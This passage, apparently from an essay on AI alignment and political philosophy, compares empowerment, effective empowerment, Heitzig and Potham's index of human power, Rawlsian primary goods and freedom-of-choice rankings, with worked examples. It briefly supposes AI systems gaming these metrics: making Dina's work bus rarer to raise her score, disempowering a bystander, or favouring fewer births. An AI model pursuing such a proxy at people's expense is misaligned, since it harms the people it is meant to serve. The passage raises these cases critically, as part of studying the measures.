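Here A is a sequence of n actions, and S is the sensor reading n steps later. The mutual information, I(A; S), is the number of bits that S reveals about A on average. In a later introduction, also titled *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain the measure as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world". Many later researchers replace the sensor reading with the state of the world, because otherwise an agent could score highly by standing in front of a mirror, where it sees everything it does.

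Suppose Dina is at a bus stop, the buses now have ramps, and four routes each lead reliably to a different place: work, the clinic, her friends and the park. Anyone who sees where she ends up can tell which bus she took. It takes two yes-or-no questions to identify one option out of four, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the four buses go to the clinic, she can reach only three places, and her empowerment falls to log2(3), or about 1.58 bits. In general, when each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach.

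| Dina's situation | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|
| The buses have steps, so she stays at the stop whatever she chooses | 0 |
| Two buses to two places, each going to the other's destination 10% of the time | 0.53 |
| Four buses, two of which go to the same place | 1.58 |
| Four buses to four places | 2 |
| The same, plus a fifth bus to a landfill site | 2.32 |
| Four buses to four places, with three benches in the park counted as separate states | 2.58 |

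Dina's empowerment is 0 bits before the city fits ramps and 2 bits afterwards, although her income and rights are the same. An AI could therefore detect what the ramps do for her, which an index of primary goods did not measure, without knowing where she wants to go.

The bottom two rows of the table are less reassuring. A route to a landfill site adds as much as a route to a hospital would. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent can produce a flash of light that it can see in the dark, this counts towards its empowerment whether or not the flash is any use. If the AI counts each bench in the park as a separate state, the park contributes three options instead of one. Similarly, near-duplicates of one response could change which response won under Borda count. Klyubin and colleagues discuss a related case, in which turning a page with the left or right hand has the same result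 if we look only at the page, but different results if we include what the reader feels.

Someone also has to choose the horizon n, and looking at a single moment can hide a difference in control. Suppose Ben can have lunch in either of two cafés and dinner in either of two restaurants. In one town his choice of café determines the restaurant, and in another he can choose them separately. Both towns offer him two places at lunchtime and two in the evening, so his empowerment is 1 bit at either time. But the second town gives him four possible days and the first gives him only two. Turner and colleagues object to empowerment on these grounds and prefer their own measure, which averages over goals. They add that researchers could adjust empowerment to cover whole sequences of states, and Klyubin and colleagues' original definition already allows for this. With that change, Ben has 1 bit in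 the first town and 2 in the second. (Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power likewise starts from the goals a person can attain.)

### Effective empowerment

The maximum in the definition causes another difficulty. Some short sequence of keystrokes would give Dina control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so if we count everything she could physically type, that money is within her reach, even though she has no way of finding the sequence. Turner and colleagues make the same point about a lottery, where a person could choose the winning ticket but hardly has the power to win. To measure a real person's options, an AI has to consider what she knows and can work out.

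Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace the maximum with the person's actual behaviour. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between what she does and where she later ends up, given how she and the AI in fact behave:

effective empowerment = the expected sum over times t of γ^t × I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Here a_t is her action at time t, s_t is the state at that time, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far into the future the measure extends. When γ is 0.9, s⁺ is about ten steps ahead on average, and later actions count for gradually less in the sum. An AI can estimate the measure by watching what happens, without working out which actions would be possible for someone more knowledgeable.

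Suppose Dina takes the bus to work on 70% of her trips and each of the other three buses on 10%. Looking only at where each trip ends, her choice of bus carries 1.36 bits, out of a maximum of 2. Adding the bus to the landfill site makes no difference if she never takes it, so effective empowerment solves that problem. But it ignores every option that a person doesn't take, whatever her reason. Mira has given up on training courses, so offering her one adds nothing, although the original measure would count it. Adaptation to deprivation therefore creates the same weakness in effective empowerment as in aggregated preferences.

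An AI could also raise the figure without helping Dina. If it made the bus to work so infrequent that she used all four buses equally often, the information in her choices would rise from 1.36 to 2 bits, but she would get to work less often than she wants.

### From empowerment to reward

Myers and colleagues also proved a theorem that connects effective empowerment to what people want. Under their assumptions,

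average reward ≥ (e / β) × √(effective empowerment)

where e is about 2.72 and β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for her. The average is over possible goals, and the authors scale rewards so that it lies between 0 and 1. (Effective empowerment is in natural units here, each worth about 1.44 bits.) If β is 5 and effective empowerment is 1, a person's average reward is at least 0.54.

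The proof has three main steps. First, a person's present action is linked to her distant future only through her goal, so the action can't reveal more about that future than it reveals about her goal. Second, if her actions reveal a lot about her goal, she must choose far from randomly. Third, because she is only noisily rational, she chooses this way only when some options are clearly better for her than others, which means she can obtain a good deal of reward.

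The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- One person and one AI act in the same environment, and the person's reward depends only on its state.
- Her goal comes from a uniform distribution, so that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely. The text describes these rewards as averaging zero, but the printed formula doesn't have that property, apparently because of a misprint.
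- She chooses by a formula much like Bradley-Terry, in which better actions are more probable, and her choices take into account how the AI behaves.
- Given enough time, she can reach any state.
- The horizon is long enough, meaning that γ is sufficiently close to 1. The theorem gives no figure for how close.
- The calculation of effective empowerment takes into account the whole history of states and of her past actions.

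One of the method's main attractions is that the AI can pursue effective empowerment without a model of how people choose. But the guarantee requires such a model, and it is close to the one Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticised on the grounds that people's mistakes are systematic. The guarantee also requires every state to stay within reach, which is probably even less realistic. The proof uses this requirement to conclude that a person's present situation eventually stops mattering, which isn't true if she makes decisions she can't reverse. Myers and colleagues themselves warn that a family with a child has fewer places to go on holiday, and that nobody wants an AI to stop people having children for that reason.

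Even where all the assumptions hold, the theorem only gives a lower bound on the average, and raising that bound doesn't necessarily raise the actual average. With β at 5, suppose one way of assisting people gives them an effective empowerment of 0.25 and another gives them 1. The guaranteed averages are 0.27 and 0.54, but the actual averages could be 0.9 and 0.6, since both are above their bounds. An AI that maximised effective empowerment would then choose the second way and leave people worse off on average.

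### An average over possible goals

The theorem guarantees still less about any particular person. Suppose Dina can't use any of the buses now, and an AI can open either the routes to work, the clinic and the park, or the routes to her friends and the clinic. Her reward is 1 if she can get to the one place she wants to go and 0 otherwise, and each of the four places is equally likely to be where she wants to go.

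| Routes the AI opens | Empowerment in bits | Average reward over the four goals | Reward if she wants to see her friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, clinic and park | 1.58 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Friends and clinic | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

An AI that maximises empowerment opens three routes, and so does one that maximises the average over goals. If Dina wants to see her friends, she gets nothing. The average of 0.75 is still correct, because it counts three goals she might have had but doesn't. No guarantee about the average can rule out this outcome unless the average is so high that every goal must do well. With a hundred equally likely goals, the average could be 0.99 while her actual goal gets zero.

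Myers and colleagues note that the distribution can also represent a population of people with different goals, in which case the average is taken over real people. If a thousand people's goals were spread evenly over the four places, opening three routes would serve 750 and leave 250 stranded. An AI might well be right to open those three routes if it had no better option, but it would need a principle for weighing the 750 against the 250, just as it would if it aggregated their preferences.

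Cannell defends ignoring individual goals on the grounds that values change over time and errors in modelling them compound. He thinks an AI that handled this uncertainty properly would spread its beliefs as widely as possible over the goals people might have in future, and that maximising empowerment amounts to the same thing. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the distant future, but Dina wants to see her friends this evening, and the AI could find this out by asking her.

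If the other three goals stay equally likely, opening the route to Dina's friends gives the better average once the AI is more than 40% confident that she wants to reach them. As its confidence rises, the average depends more on that one goal, and at 100% the average is Dina's own score. An AI that averages over possible goals therefore moves towards satisfying her preferences as it learns about her, unless its designers decide it should stop.

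## An index of human power for many people

An AI that expands one person's options can easily reduce somebody else's. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep her calendar flexible by reserving scarce meeting rooms, leaving her colleagues with nowhere to meet. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in simulated grid worlds. They trained an assistant to raise one user's effective empowerment, with an objective that left out the options of a bystander pursuing his own goals. Depending on the set-up, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with a comparison assistant in 27% to 96% of the layouts.

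An AI that serves many people therefore needs a rule for combining their options. Heitzig and Potham proposed one in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They revised it in 2026 and derived more of its formulas from axioms, conditions they think any measure of human power should meet.

### What the AI has to know

Heitzig and Potham define human power as roughly the number of possible goals a person could attain, giving more weight to goals the person can attain more reliably. They use it in place of channel capacity, the measure that Klyubin and colleagues call empowerment, which they reject because it has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Channel capacity also doesn't account for people's mistakes and includes no rule for combining the values for several people.

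A goal here is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which Dina is with her friends this evening. To calculate her power, the AI needs three things:

- a world model, which gives the possible states, what everyone can do in each, and how likely each result is
- a set of possible goals, wide enough that every state of the world belongs to at least one of them
- a model of how people would act if they had a given goal, including their mistakes, habits and social norms

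The AI doesn't need to know or guess which goal Dina has. Heitzig and Potham think an AI can't rely on people's goals, because they change too much and behaviour reveals them too poorly. They hope to derive the set of possible goals from language models, which contain a lot of statistical information about what people want. The choice of goals in that set can change the results considerably.

The model of how people act helps with two earlier difficulties. If Dina wanted billions in cryptocurrency, she would almost certainly fail to type the right keys, so that possibility adds almost nothing to her power. Effective empowerment left out the training courses that Mira no longer applies for, but human power depends on what would happen if she wanted a place, so an open place counts even though she has given up. However, if developers fit the model to her record of not applying, it may predict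 that she wouldn't get a place even if she wanted one, and human power would then leave out the courses too.

### The chance of attaining one goal

The first level of the index is a person's capability to attain a single goal, written C. It equals 1 once she has attained the goal. Before that,

C now = γ_h × the expected value of C at the next step

where γ_h is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later success count for less. If a goal takes three steps and is sure to succeed, C is 0.73 when γ_h is 0.9. If it has only a 50% chance of success, C is 0.36.

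The axioms for this level are fairly weak. C must depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events. It must be 0 if the person can't reach the goal and below 1 until she does, and the AI must be able to calculate it from the values of C that might hold at the next step. Heitzig and Potham prove that many formulas satisfy these conditions and two further technical ones. They choose the discounted probability because it is the simplest, and call this a "pragmatic choice".

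When the AI estimates Ben's chance of attaining a goal, it averages over all the goals other people might have. This estimate can be wrong if many people want the same thing. Suppose Ben would like a flat in the city centre, and only a few of the possible goals involve such a flat. The AI will then expect little competition and estimate that his chance is good. If nearly everyone wants one, his real chance is much lower.

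### One person's power

The next level combines a person's chances of attaining all her possible goals:

individual power = log2 of the sum, over all possible goals, of C^ζ

The parameter ζ, which is greater than 1, sets how much reliability matters. Suppose ζ is 2 and there is no discount for delay. If Dina can attain two goals for certain, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2, and she has log2(2) = 1 bit of power. If she can attain four goals with a probability of 50% each, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, and she has log2(1) = 0 bits. If ζ were 1, she would have 1 bit in both cases.

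| Dina's situation, with four places as her possible goals | Power in bits (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|
| She can reach whichever place she wants | 2 |
| She can try for any of them, but takes the wrong bus 20% of the time | 1.36 |
| Whichever place she wants, she has a 50% chance of getting there | 0 |
| The bus always takes her to work, whatever she wants | 0 |
| The bus takes her to one of the four at random, whatever she wants | −2 |

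Here the axioms determine the form of the formula. The proof has three stages.

1. Power depends only on how many goals have each chance of success, and not on which goals they are. It rises whenever any chance rises. If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, how attainable it is doesn't affect which situation ranks higher. These conditions imply that the AI must transform each chance in the same way, add up the results, and possibly transform the total. Adding an unreachable goal must change nothing, so such a goal contributes 0.
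2. Moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power. Multiplying all chances by the same factor, as a general delay would, must not change which of two situations ranks higher. The only transformation of each chance that fits is a power, C^ζ, with ζ above 1.
3. If two parts of a person's life don't affect each other, her power over both together must be the sum of her power over each. With four places to go and two films to choose from, Dina has eight combinations, and her 2 bits and 1 bit must make 3. This requires a logarithm.

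In 2025 Heitzig and Potham called the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary", so the third stage is an improvement. But the proof is only as convincing as its axioms, and the preference for reliability is open to question. Say Dina has a 60% chance of getting to work if she wants to go there, and a 40% chance of getting to her friends if she wants to see them. Changing these to 90% and 10% raises her power from −0.94 to −0.29 bits, even though it leaves her much worse off if she wants to see her friends.

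The axioms also leave the value of ζ open. Heitzig and Potham favour 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. With four possible outcomes, someone who fully controls the result has 2 bits, and someone whose result is completely random has −2. Symmetry isn't much of a moral argument for choosing 2, though. In the last two rows of the table, Dina has no say in where she goes, yet her index is 2 bits higher if she always ends up at work.

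### Combining different people's power

To combine people, the AI uses

aggregate power = −log2 of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξ × individual power)

where ξ is a positive number. Suppose ξ is 1. If Ann has 3 bits of power and Ben has 1, the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625, and aggregate power is about 0.68 bits. If they have 2 bits each, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, and aggregate power is 1 bit. The total number of bits is the same in both cases, but the index ranks the equal distribution higher.

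Several axioms resemble those for individual power. Only people's power counts, not their names, and more power for anyone is better. Neither people whom a decision doesn't affect nor a general delay may change which option ranks higher. Under one unusual axiom, adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. Heitzig and Potham also require either that transfers from a more powerful person to a less powerful one increase the total, or that some losses to one person can't be offset by any gain to an equally powerful one. They prove that either requirement, combined with the other axioms, leads to the terms 2^(−ξ × power). The outer logarithm again comes from adding up independent parts of life, although they can require this only for a population of one.

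The axiom about an all-powerful person implies that a person's contribution must approach zero as her power grows without limit. Together with the condition about delays, this rules out formulas that are neutral towards inequality or favour it. A designer who accepts those two axioms and the basic ones is therefore committed to inequality aversion, even if she does not add it as a separate requirement.

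The requirement about transfers is also more demanding than the same requirement for money. Suppose Ben can choose among 1,024 goals (10 bits) and Dina among 4 (2 bits). Moving one bit from him to her takes away 512 of his options and gives her 4 more. According to the axiom, this is always an improvement. Someone could reasonably want to help Dina and still think Ben loses too much.

Trade-offs over smaller losses are less extreme. In a footnote to the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham work out examples where ξ is 1. If Ben loses one of his 20 certain options, giving two more to someone who also has 20 is enough to make up for the loss, as is giving five more to someone who has 40.

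That paper set ξ to 1 to protect a person's last binary choice. The 2026 version lets ξ vary and shows that no gains to k other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking someone from 1 bit to 0, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. If ξ is 2, k can be at most 3. Four people with 1 bit each then contribute 1/4 each, so the sum is 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, her term alone is 1, and the other three terms are always above zero, so the sum rises and aggregate power falls however much the other three gain.

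But the protection can fail if a fourth person also gains, since gains of more than 1 bit each for those four would outweigh the loss. In a large population, the protection almost disappears. With ξ at 1 and a million other people who each have 1 bit, a gain of less than two millionths of a bit each would justify taking away one person's last choice. ξ would have to be about 20 to rule this out however large the gain. Heitzig and Potham worry that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But for an AI that serves a whole country, a ξ of 1 or 2 does not come close to guaranteeing such rights.

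### Between the difference principle and a sum

Rawls's difference principle is concerned only with the worst-off, while a simple sum of people's power is the same however that power is distributed. Heitzig and Potham's index falls between the two. Suppose an AI can choose among three policies for Dina and Ben.

| Dina's and Ben's power in bits | Sum | Lowest | Aggregate power (ξ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
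| 1 and 6 | 7 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.68 |
| 2.1 and 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.10 |

The first policy has the highest sum, and the second has the highest index. A difference principle applied to power favours the third, which takes 1.9 bits from Ben to give Dina 0.1 bits. Arrow objected to this sort of result, and the index avoids it at moderate values of ξ. If ξ is below about 0.29, the index ranks the first policy highest, as the sum does. If ξ is above about 10, it ranks the third policy highest, as the difference principle does. The index doesn't settle the dispute between Rawls and his critics, but it turns it into a dispute about the value of ξ.

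The comparison with Rawls is only partial, because he put the basic liberties first, while Heitzig and Potham's index counts them only through the goals that people can attain with them.

Harsanyi's sum also differs from the sum in the table because it adds up utilities, which reflect how much people care about outcomes. Heitzig and Potham don't have to compare Ben's utilities with Ana's, since everyone's chance of attaining a goal lies between 0 and 1. They note that this also rules out "utility monsters", people whose enormous utilities would dominate the total. But it does so by giving a goal that someone is certain to attain the same value for everyone. A choice between two life-saving treatments and a choice between two kinds of coffee each count as 1 bit. In the Pell Grant example, an index of human power would also ignore how much the information matters to poor students.

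The index's aversion to inequality doesn't prevent all concentration of resources. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which two people share one unit of a resource, and each person's power in bits is the square of their share. If one person gets everything, the two have 1 bit and 0 bits, and aggregate power is −0.58 when ξ is 1. If they split it equally, each has a quarter of a bit, and aggregate power is −0.75. Aggregate power is therefore higher when one person gets everything. That may be right for something like a wheelchair, which is useless if divided. When power grows in proportion to resources, or more slowly, an equal split gives the highest aggregate power.

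### Time and uncertainty

The last two levels combine aggregate power over time and across the different ways events could turn out. For time, the formula is

power over time = −log2 of the sum, over all steps, of γ_r^t × 2^(−η × aggregate power at step t)

where γ_r, between 0 and 1, discounts the future, and η sets how strongly the AI should avoid ups and downs. With η at 1 and discounting ignored, aggregate power of 3 bits followed by 1 bit comes to 0.68, and 2 bits at both steps come to 1, as in the example of Ann and Ben.

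Heitzig and Potham state that their axioms for combining power over time allow three forms: an ordinary discounted sum, a form that favours unevenness, and a form that penalises it. They choose the third because they want the AI to even out power over time. They may not have needed to choose, because only the third form satisfies their axiom that adding a final moment of unlimited power must change nothing.

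The axioms allow the AI to handle uncertainty by using the average, favouring gambles or avoiding them. Heitzig and Potham choose to avoid them, and a parameter ρ sets how strongly. With ρ at 1, a coin toss between 1 bit and 3 bits of power over time is worth 1.68 bits, while a certain 2 bits is worth 2. The AI can calculate the result recursively, working from each step to the next, only when ρ is exactly 1. This makes 1 an attractive value, but the reason is unrelated to how much risk people should bear.

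The index combines people first and time second, so it doesn't reflect whether the same person is always behind. Suppose Ann has 3 bits of power and Ben has 1 this year, and next year they swap. Aggregate power is 0.68 in both years, the same as if they never swapped. Rawls would see a large difference between the two cases, since he compared people's prospects over whole lives.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham give an alternative that combines each person's power over her lifetime before combining across people. With ξ at 2, η and ρ at 1, and no discounting, taking turns scores 0.36 and leaving Ben permanently behind scores −0.09. They prefer the original order for practical reasons. It gives the AI a measure of everyone's current power, which it can use as a reward in training, and economists often use the same order when they study growth and climate policy.

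### Who sets the parameters

The finished index has six parameters that express value judgements.

| Parameter | What a larger value does | Value in the 2025 simulation |
|---|---|---|
| γ_h | Gives more weight to goals that take a long time | 0.99 |
| ζ | Gives more weight to reliable goals | 2 |
| ξ | Protects the least powerful more | 1 |
| γ_r | Gives more weight to people's future power | 0.99 |
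| η | Penalises uneven power over time more | 1.1 |
| ρ | Penalises uncertainty more | 1 (implied) |

The simulation involved only one person, so it didn't test how ξ trades one person's power against another's. The meaning of some of the values also depends on how long a step lasts. With γ_r at 0.99, people's power a year from now gets 99% of the weight of their power today if a step is a year, but less than 3% if a step is a day.

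Heitzig and Potham explain what each parameter does but don't propose a procedure for choosing the values. A population could vote on them, but voters are unlikely to have a view on whether ξ should be 1 or 2. It would be easier to ask people to choose among policies like the three for Dina and Ben, then work out which values fit their answers. This would rely on people's preferences again, though about a public rule rather than their own lives. Their answers might also depend on the example, since a ξ that seems generous to the worse-off of two people protects almost nobody in a population of a million.

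Publishing six numbers is still more transparent than leaving a voting rule hidden in a reward model. However, most of an index's weights are implicit in its set of possible goals. If more of those goals require money than free time, money will add more to a person's power, even though nobody wrote down a weight for it.

### Gaps in the index

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they haven't studied people's ability to influence each other's power. They also call for independent experts to look for failures in the whole approach, because an AI could adopt a convenient but inaccurate world model, particularly of human behaviour, and then credit people with power they don't have. They expect the formulas to miss subtle aspects of power, so they say the AI should maximise the index only "softly", choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always the highest-scoring one.

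The index also leaves out what people can do together. No single employee can win shorter hours for everyone, so each has a low chance of attaining that goal, even if a union could achieve it easily. An AI might then treat a change that made organising harder as a small loss. Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote that designers could also measure the power of groups, using goals that a group might share. But the number of possible groups doubles with each additional person, so someone would have to decide which ones to include.

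They also mention that questions about population ethics, and about who counts as human, are likely to arise in large applications. These questions already arise in the formula for aggregate power. Adding an all-powerful person leaves the total unchanged, so adding anyone less powerful must lower it. When ξ is 1, two people with 2 bits each have an aggregate power of 1, and adding a third person with 2 bits reduces it to 0.42. This does no harm while the list of people is fixed. But an AI whose decisions affect how many people are born would have a reason to prefer fewer births, and if its designers removed people from the list when they died, each death would raise the score.

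## Whether measures of means and options are neutral

People who propose an index of means or options usually claim that it doesn't take sides between ways of life, but they don't all mean the same thing by this. Rawls claimed neutrality of justification and of aim. He thought people with different conceptions of the good could accept the argument for primary goods, and that institutions built on it would not be designed to favour any of those conceptions. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he gave up neutrality of effect as impracticable. Nussbaum likewise offers her capabilities as a list that people of different religions can endorse for political purposes. Heitzig and Potham call their approach to human power "goal-agnostic", since the AI neither knows nor guesses what anyone wants, which is also a claim about justification and aim. Their "Neutrality" axiom is much weaker, since it requires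 only that equally attainable goals on the designers' list count equally and doesn't restrict what goes on the list.

Nobody promises neutrality of effect, which is reasonable, because to make every way of life equally easy, an AI would have to give the most to people whose plans are hardest to carry out, such as Louis with his claret. A critic who points out that an index helps some people more than others therefore also has to show either that the case for the index already assumes that some ways of life are better, or that its effects are too lopsided for the people who lose out to accept it.

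### Primary goods and communal lives

Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz made this kind of objection to Rawls in 1973. Rawls had argued that people who didn't know their own conception of the good would want more primary goods rather than fewer, because such goods help with almost any plan. Nagel replied that these goods are much more useful to someone who wants to follow her own path without interference than to someone who thinks people can live well only in a certain kind of society, such as one whose members work together for a religious ideal. Schwartz described a socialist who believes that people fulfil themselves through their work and that more than a modest amount of wealth is bad for them. This socialist would want less wealth and would want to live among others who felt the same.

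Rawls had already pointed out that nobody has to accept a larger share. This resolves the monk's case, because he can give his money away, but not the socialist's, because she can't turn down wealth on her neighbours' behalf.

Suppose 100 households in a village farm their land together, which takes at least 60 households. An AI that promotes income and free choice of occupation finds a city job for every household that wants one. Fifty leave, so the shared farming ends. The other 50 can earn as much as before by farming alone, and they now have a standing offer of a city job. An index of income and choice of occupation has therefore risen or stayed level for all 100 households. But the 50 that stayed wanted the shared life of the village, and they can no longer have it.

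Rawls answered his critics in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975). He used "wealth" to mean any legal control over things that meet people's needs, including a share in what a church or a cooperative owns, so wanting a fair share of wealth is different from wanting to be rich. His principles also don't require a society to keep growing richer, and people who want a communal life are free to form associations. He added that if a way of life can't keep its followers under equal freedom and mutual toleration, we should ask whether its disappearance is a loss.

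The point about wealth answers a good part of Schwartz's objection, since a society of modest cooperatives could satisfy Rawls's principles. The last reply is weaker. The village failed because it needed 60 households and only 50 wanted to stay, which isn't much evidence of how good the life was for those 50. Somebody who wants to get rich on his own doesn't need a minimum number of other people to share his aim.

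Rawls has a stronger case if we ask what the AI should have done instead. To keep the village going against people's wishes, it would have had to stop at least ten households from leaving. It could have looked for ten households elsewhere that wanted to join, but an index of each household's primary goods gives it no reason to do so.

### The move to the needs of citizens

Rawls changed his justification of primary goods in response to criticism, and the 1999 revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) includes these changes. By his 1982 essay, he based the list of primary goods on his view of citizens and their two overriding interests. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, *Political Liberalism* then adapted his political philosophy to the "effectively permanent" disagreement between religious and philosophical outlooks in modern societies.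 He presented his view of citizens as applying only to public life, and people could combine it with very different beliefs about everything else.

This answers Schwartz more fully because the list no longer depends on a claim about what everybody wants, so a socialist who dislikes money isn't a counterexample. She can agree that people who share a state need some fair way to divide its resources. But she, or someone from a stricter tradition, can still deny that the ability to revise one's beliefs is important enough to shape the law.

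Rawls discussed religious groups that want to live apart from the modern world. He would require their children to learn their legal rights, including that leaving the faith is not a crime. He accepted that this might weaken the group's way of life, which he thought regrettable but unavoidable. An AI tutor built on the same principle would teach children these rights even if their parents asked it not to.

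So the list is still neutral in aim, because nobody chose it to weaken such groups. But its justification is neutral only among people who accept this view of citizens. They are probably a large and varied group in a country with a long democratic history, and Rawls drew his view of citizens from the public culture of such countries. A company whose chatbot has users all over the world can't assume they share that culture.

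### Why three plausible axioms lead to counting

Designers could try to avoid any view of citizens by measuring how many options a person has. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, examined where that leads. They compared sets of options, from which a person picks one, by how much freedom of choice each set offers. Their three axioms make no reference to anyone's preferences:

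- **No choice:** any two sets that contain only one option offer the same freedom.
- **Expansion:** two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, doesn't change which set offers more freedom.

If the comparisons are also transitive, so that set A ranks above set C whenever A ranks above B and B ranks above C, the only possible ranking is by the number of options. Dina's four destinations illustrate the proof.

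1. Work alone and friends alone offer the same freedom, because neither leaves any choice. By independence, adding the clinic to both keeps them equal, so work and clinic equal friends and clinic.
2. The clinic alone equals the park alone. Adding friends to both shows that friends and clinic equal friends and park.
3. So work and clinic equal friends and park. Any two pairs are equal by the same reasoning.
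4. By expansion, work and park beat work alone. Adding the clinic to both shows that work, park and clinic beat work and clinic, and therefore beat every other pair too.

Repeating these steps covers sets of any finite size. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". The theorem is perhaps most useful for showing which axioms a better measure has to violate.

A measure could ignore preferences without just counting options, by giving more credit for options that differ from each other, but independence rules this out. By the no-choice axiom, a red car alone offers as much freedom as a train alone. By independence, they remain equal when a blue car is added to both, so two cars of different colours offer as much freedom as a car and a train. Someone who rejects this has to decide which options are alike. The two economists later tried counting groups of similar options,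 so that the two cars would count as one. But a yes-or-no judgement of similarity leaves out degrees, and a red car is more like a blue car than like a van, and more like a van than like a train.

### Dreadful options

Sen objected to the no-choice axiom. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), quotes his example of going home from the office. In one case he can only hop home on one leg, and in the other he can only walk. The axiom implies that he is equally free in both cases, which Sen found absurd, since he would choose to walk. He likewise argued that a person choosing among three dreadful options has less freedom than someone choosing among three good ones. An AI that only counted options could replace Dina's routes to work, to her friends and to the park with routes to three landfill sites and report no loss of freedom.

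One reply is that Sen confuses how much freedom a person has with how much that freedom is worth. That may be right about the word "freedom". But designers are choosing something for an AI to promote, so they need to know what the freedom is worth.

If an option's worth depends on Dina's own preferences, the AI has to learn them. The political philosopher Peter Jones and the economist Robert Sugden suggested using the preferences that any reasonable person might have in her position. The AI then needn't know anything about Dina in particular. Being allowed to hop as well as walk adds nothing, because no reasonable person would rather hop. But somebody still has to decide who is reasonable, and that decision can reintroduce a view about the good life.

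There is also a technical problem. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, studied a rule that compares two sets by putting all their options together. On one reading of the rule, each set scores a point for every option in it that some reasonable person would rank first in the combined set. They showed that such comparisons can go round in a circle. Suppose Mira could have one of three sets of job offers:

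- three badly paid office jobs, each with different fixed hours
- a nursing job and a teaching job
- a well-paid office job with whatever hours she likes

The three badly paid jobs offer more freedom than nursing and teaching, by 3 to 2, since a reasonable person might rank any of the five first. Nursing and teaching offer more than the well-paid office job, by 2 to 1. But the well-paid job offers more than the three badly paid ones, by 1 to 0, because nobody who could have it would choose any of the others. An AI that always moved Mira to the set with more freedom would keep moving her around this circle forever. The rule avoids such circles only under very restrictive conditions, so filtering out options that nobody would want doesn't by itself produce a usable index.

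### Valuing flexibility means weighting future preferences

Another reason to want options is that people don't know what they will want later. The economist David Kreps analysed this idea in 1979. He considered someone who chooses a set of options today and picks one option from it tomorrow. As Barberà and colleagues present the result, it concerns a complete and transitive ranking of sets that meets two conditions:

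- A set is at least as good as any smaller set it contains.
- If adding certain options to a set gains nothing, adding them still gains nothing after the set has grown in other ways.

Kreps proved that a ranking meets both conditions exactly when some list of possible future preferences, each with a probability, produces the same ranking through this formula:

value of a set = the sum, over possible future preferences, of probability × the utility of the best option in the set

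Simply counting options is a special case of weighting them, in which every option gets the same weight. Suppose Dina will want to go to exactly one of four places, each equally likely, and getting there is worth 1. A set of three places is then worth 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, and a set of two is worth 0.5, so larger sets rank higher. A designer who counts options therefore makes the same choices as someone who thinks Dina is equally likely to want each of them, including the landfill site.

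The result doesn't show what any designer believes. Doubling the utilities under one possible preference and halving its probability relative to the others doesn't change the ranking, so many different sets of weights fit. Barberà and colleagues also describe a model in which a person knows her tastes perfectly but worries that some options will disappear, like dishes on a restaurant menu. She may rank sets the same way as somebody unsure of their own tastes. But Dina has reason to care about the weights even if nobody believes in them, because the AI treats her as if they were correct.

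The condition that a larger set of options is never worse isn't neutral either. A recovering gambler may prefer a town without a casino, and a monk may value his vow partly because it closes off other lives, though Puppe and Xu call a similar axiom uncontroversial. No choice of weights in Kreps's formula can represent either man's preference, because adding an option never lowers the value of the best one. Human power represents the gambler's preference better. If the AI's model of his behaviour predicts that he would lose his savings at a casino, opening one reduces his chances of attaining his other goals. But human power represents the monk's preference no better than Kreps's formula does, because his vow makes many goals on the list harder to attain.

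### Red cars and blue cars

The AI measures in the previous two sections depend on how designers describe the options. Suppose Dina can travel by train or by car, which gives her 1 bit of empowerment. If the car comes in red or blue and the AI's world model records the colour, she has three options and log2(3), or about 1.58 bits. The AI would value the second colour as much as a new ferry, even though the colour is no use to Dina if she only wants to get to work.

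Effective empowerment has the same weakness. If Dina takes the train half the time and splits her car journeys equally between the two colours, the information in her choices rises from 1 bit to 1.5 bits.

Whether a difference between cars is trivial depends on what people care about, so an AI can't learn which differences to ignore just by examining the cars. One conservative Mennonite church in Pennsylvania, for example, has traditionally expected its members to drive plain black cars. If designers told the AI to ignore colour, it would overlook that a town where every car is red offers these members no acceptable car.

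Human power counts goals instead of states, so designers can leave colour out. If Dina's only travel goal is to arrive at work, the blue car adds nothing to her power. But designers now have to decide how finely to divide the goals. Suppose Nora is devout and can be certain of attaining four goals, which gives her 2 bits of power. An AI can get her either a higher wage or free afternoons for prayer.

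| How designers list the goals | Goals added by the wage | Goals added by the afternoons | Power with the wage | Power with the afternoons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases in detail, prayer as one goal | 4 | 1 | 3 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Purchases as one goal, each kind of prayer separately | 1 | 4 | 2.32 bits | 3 bits |

Nora's life and the two offers are the same in both rows. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state of the world belong to at least one goal, and both lists can meet this requirement.

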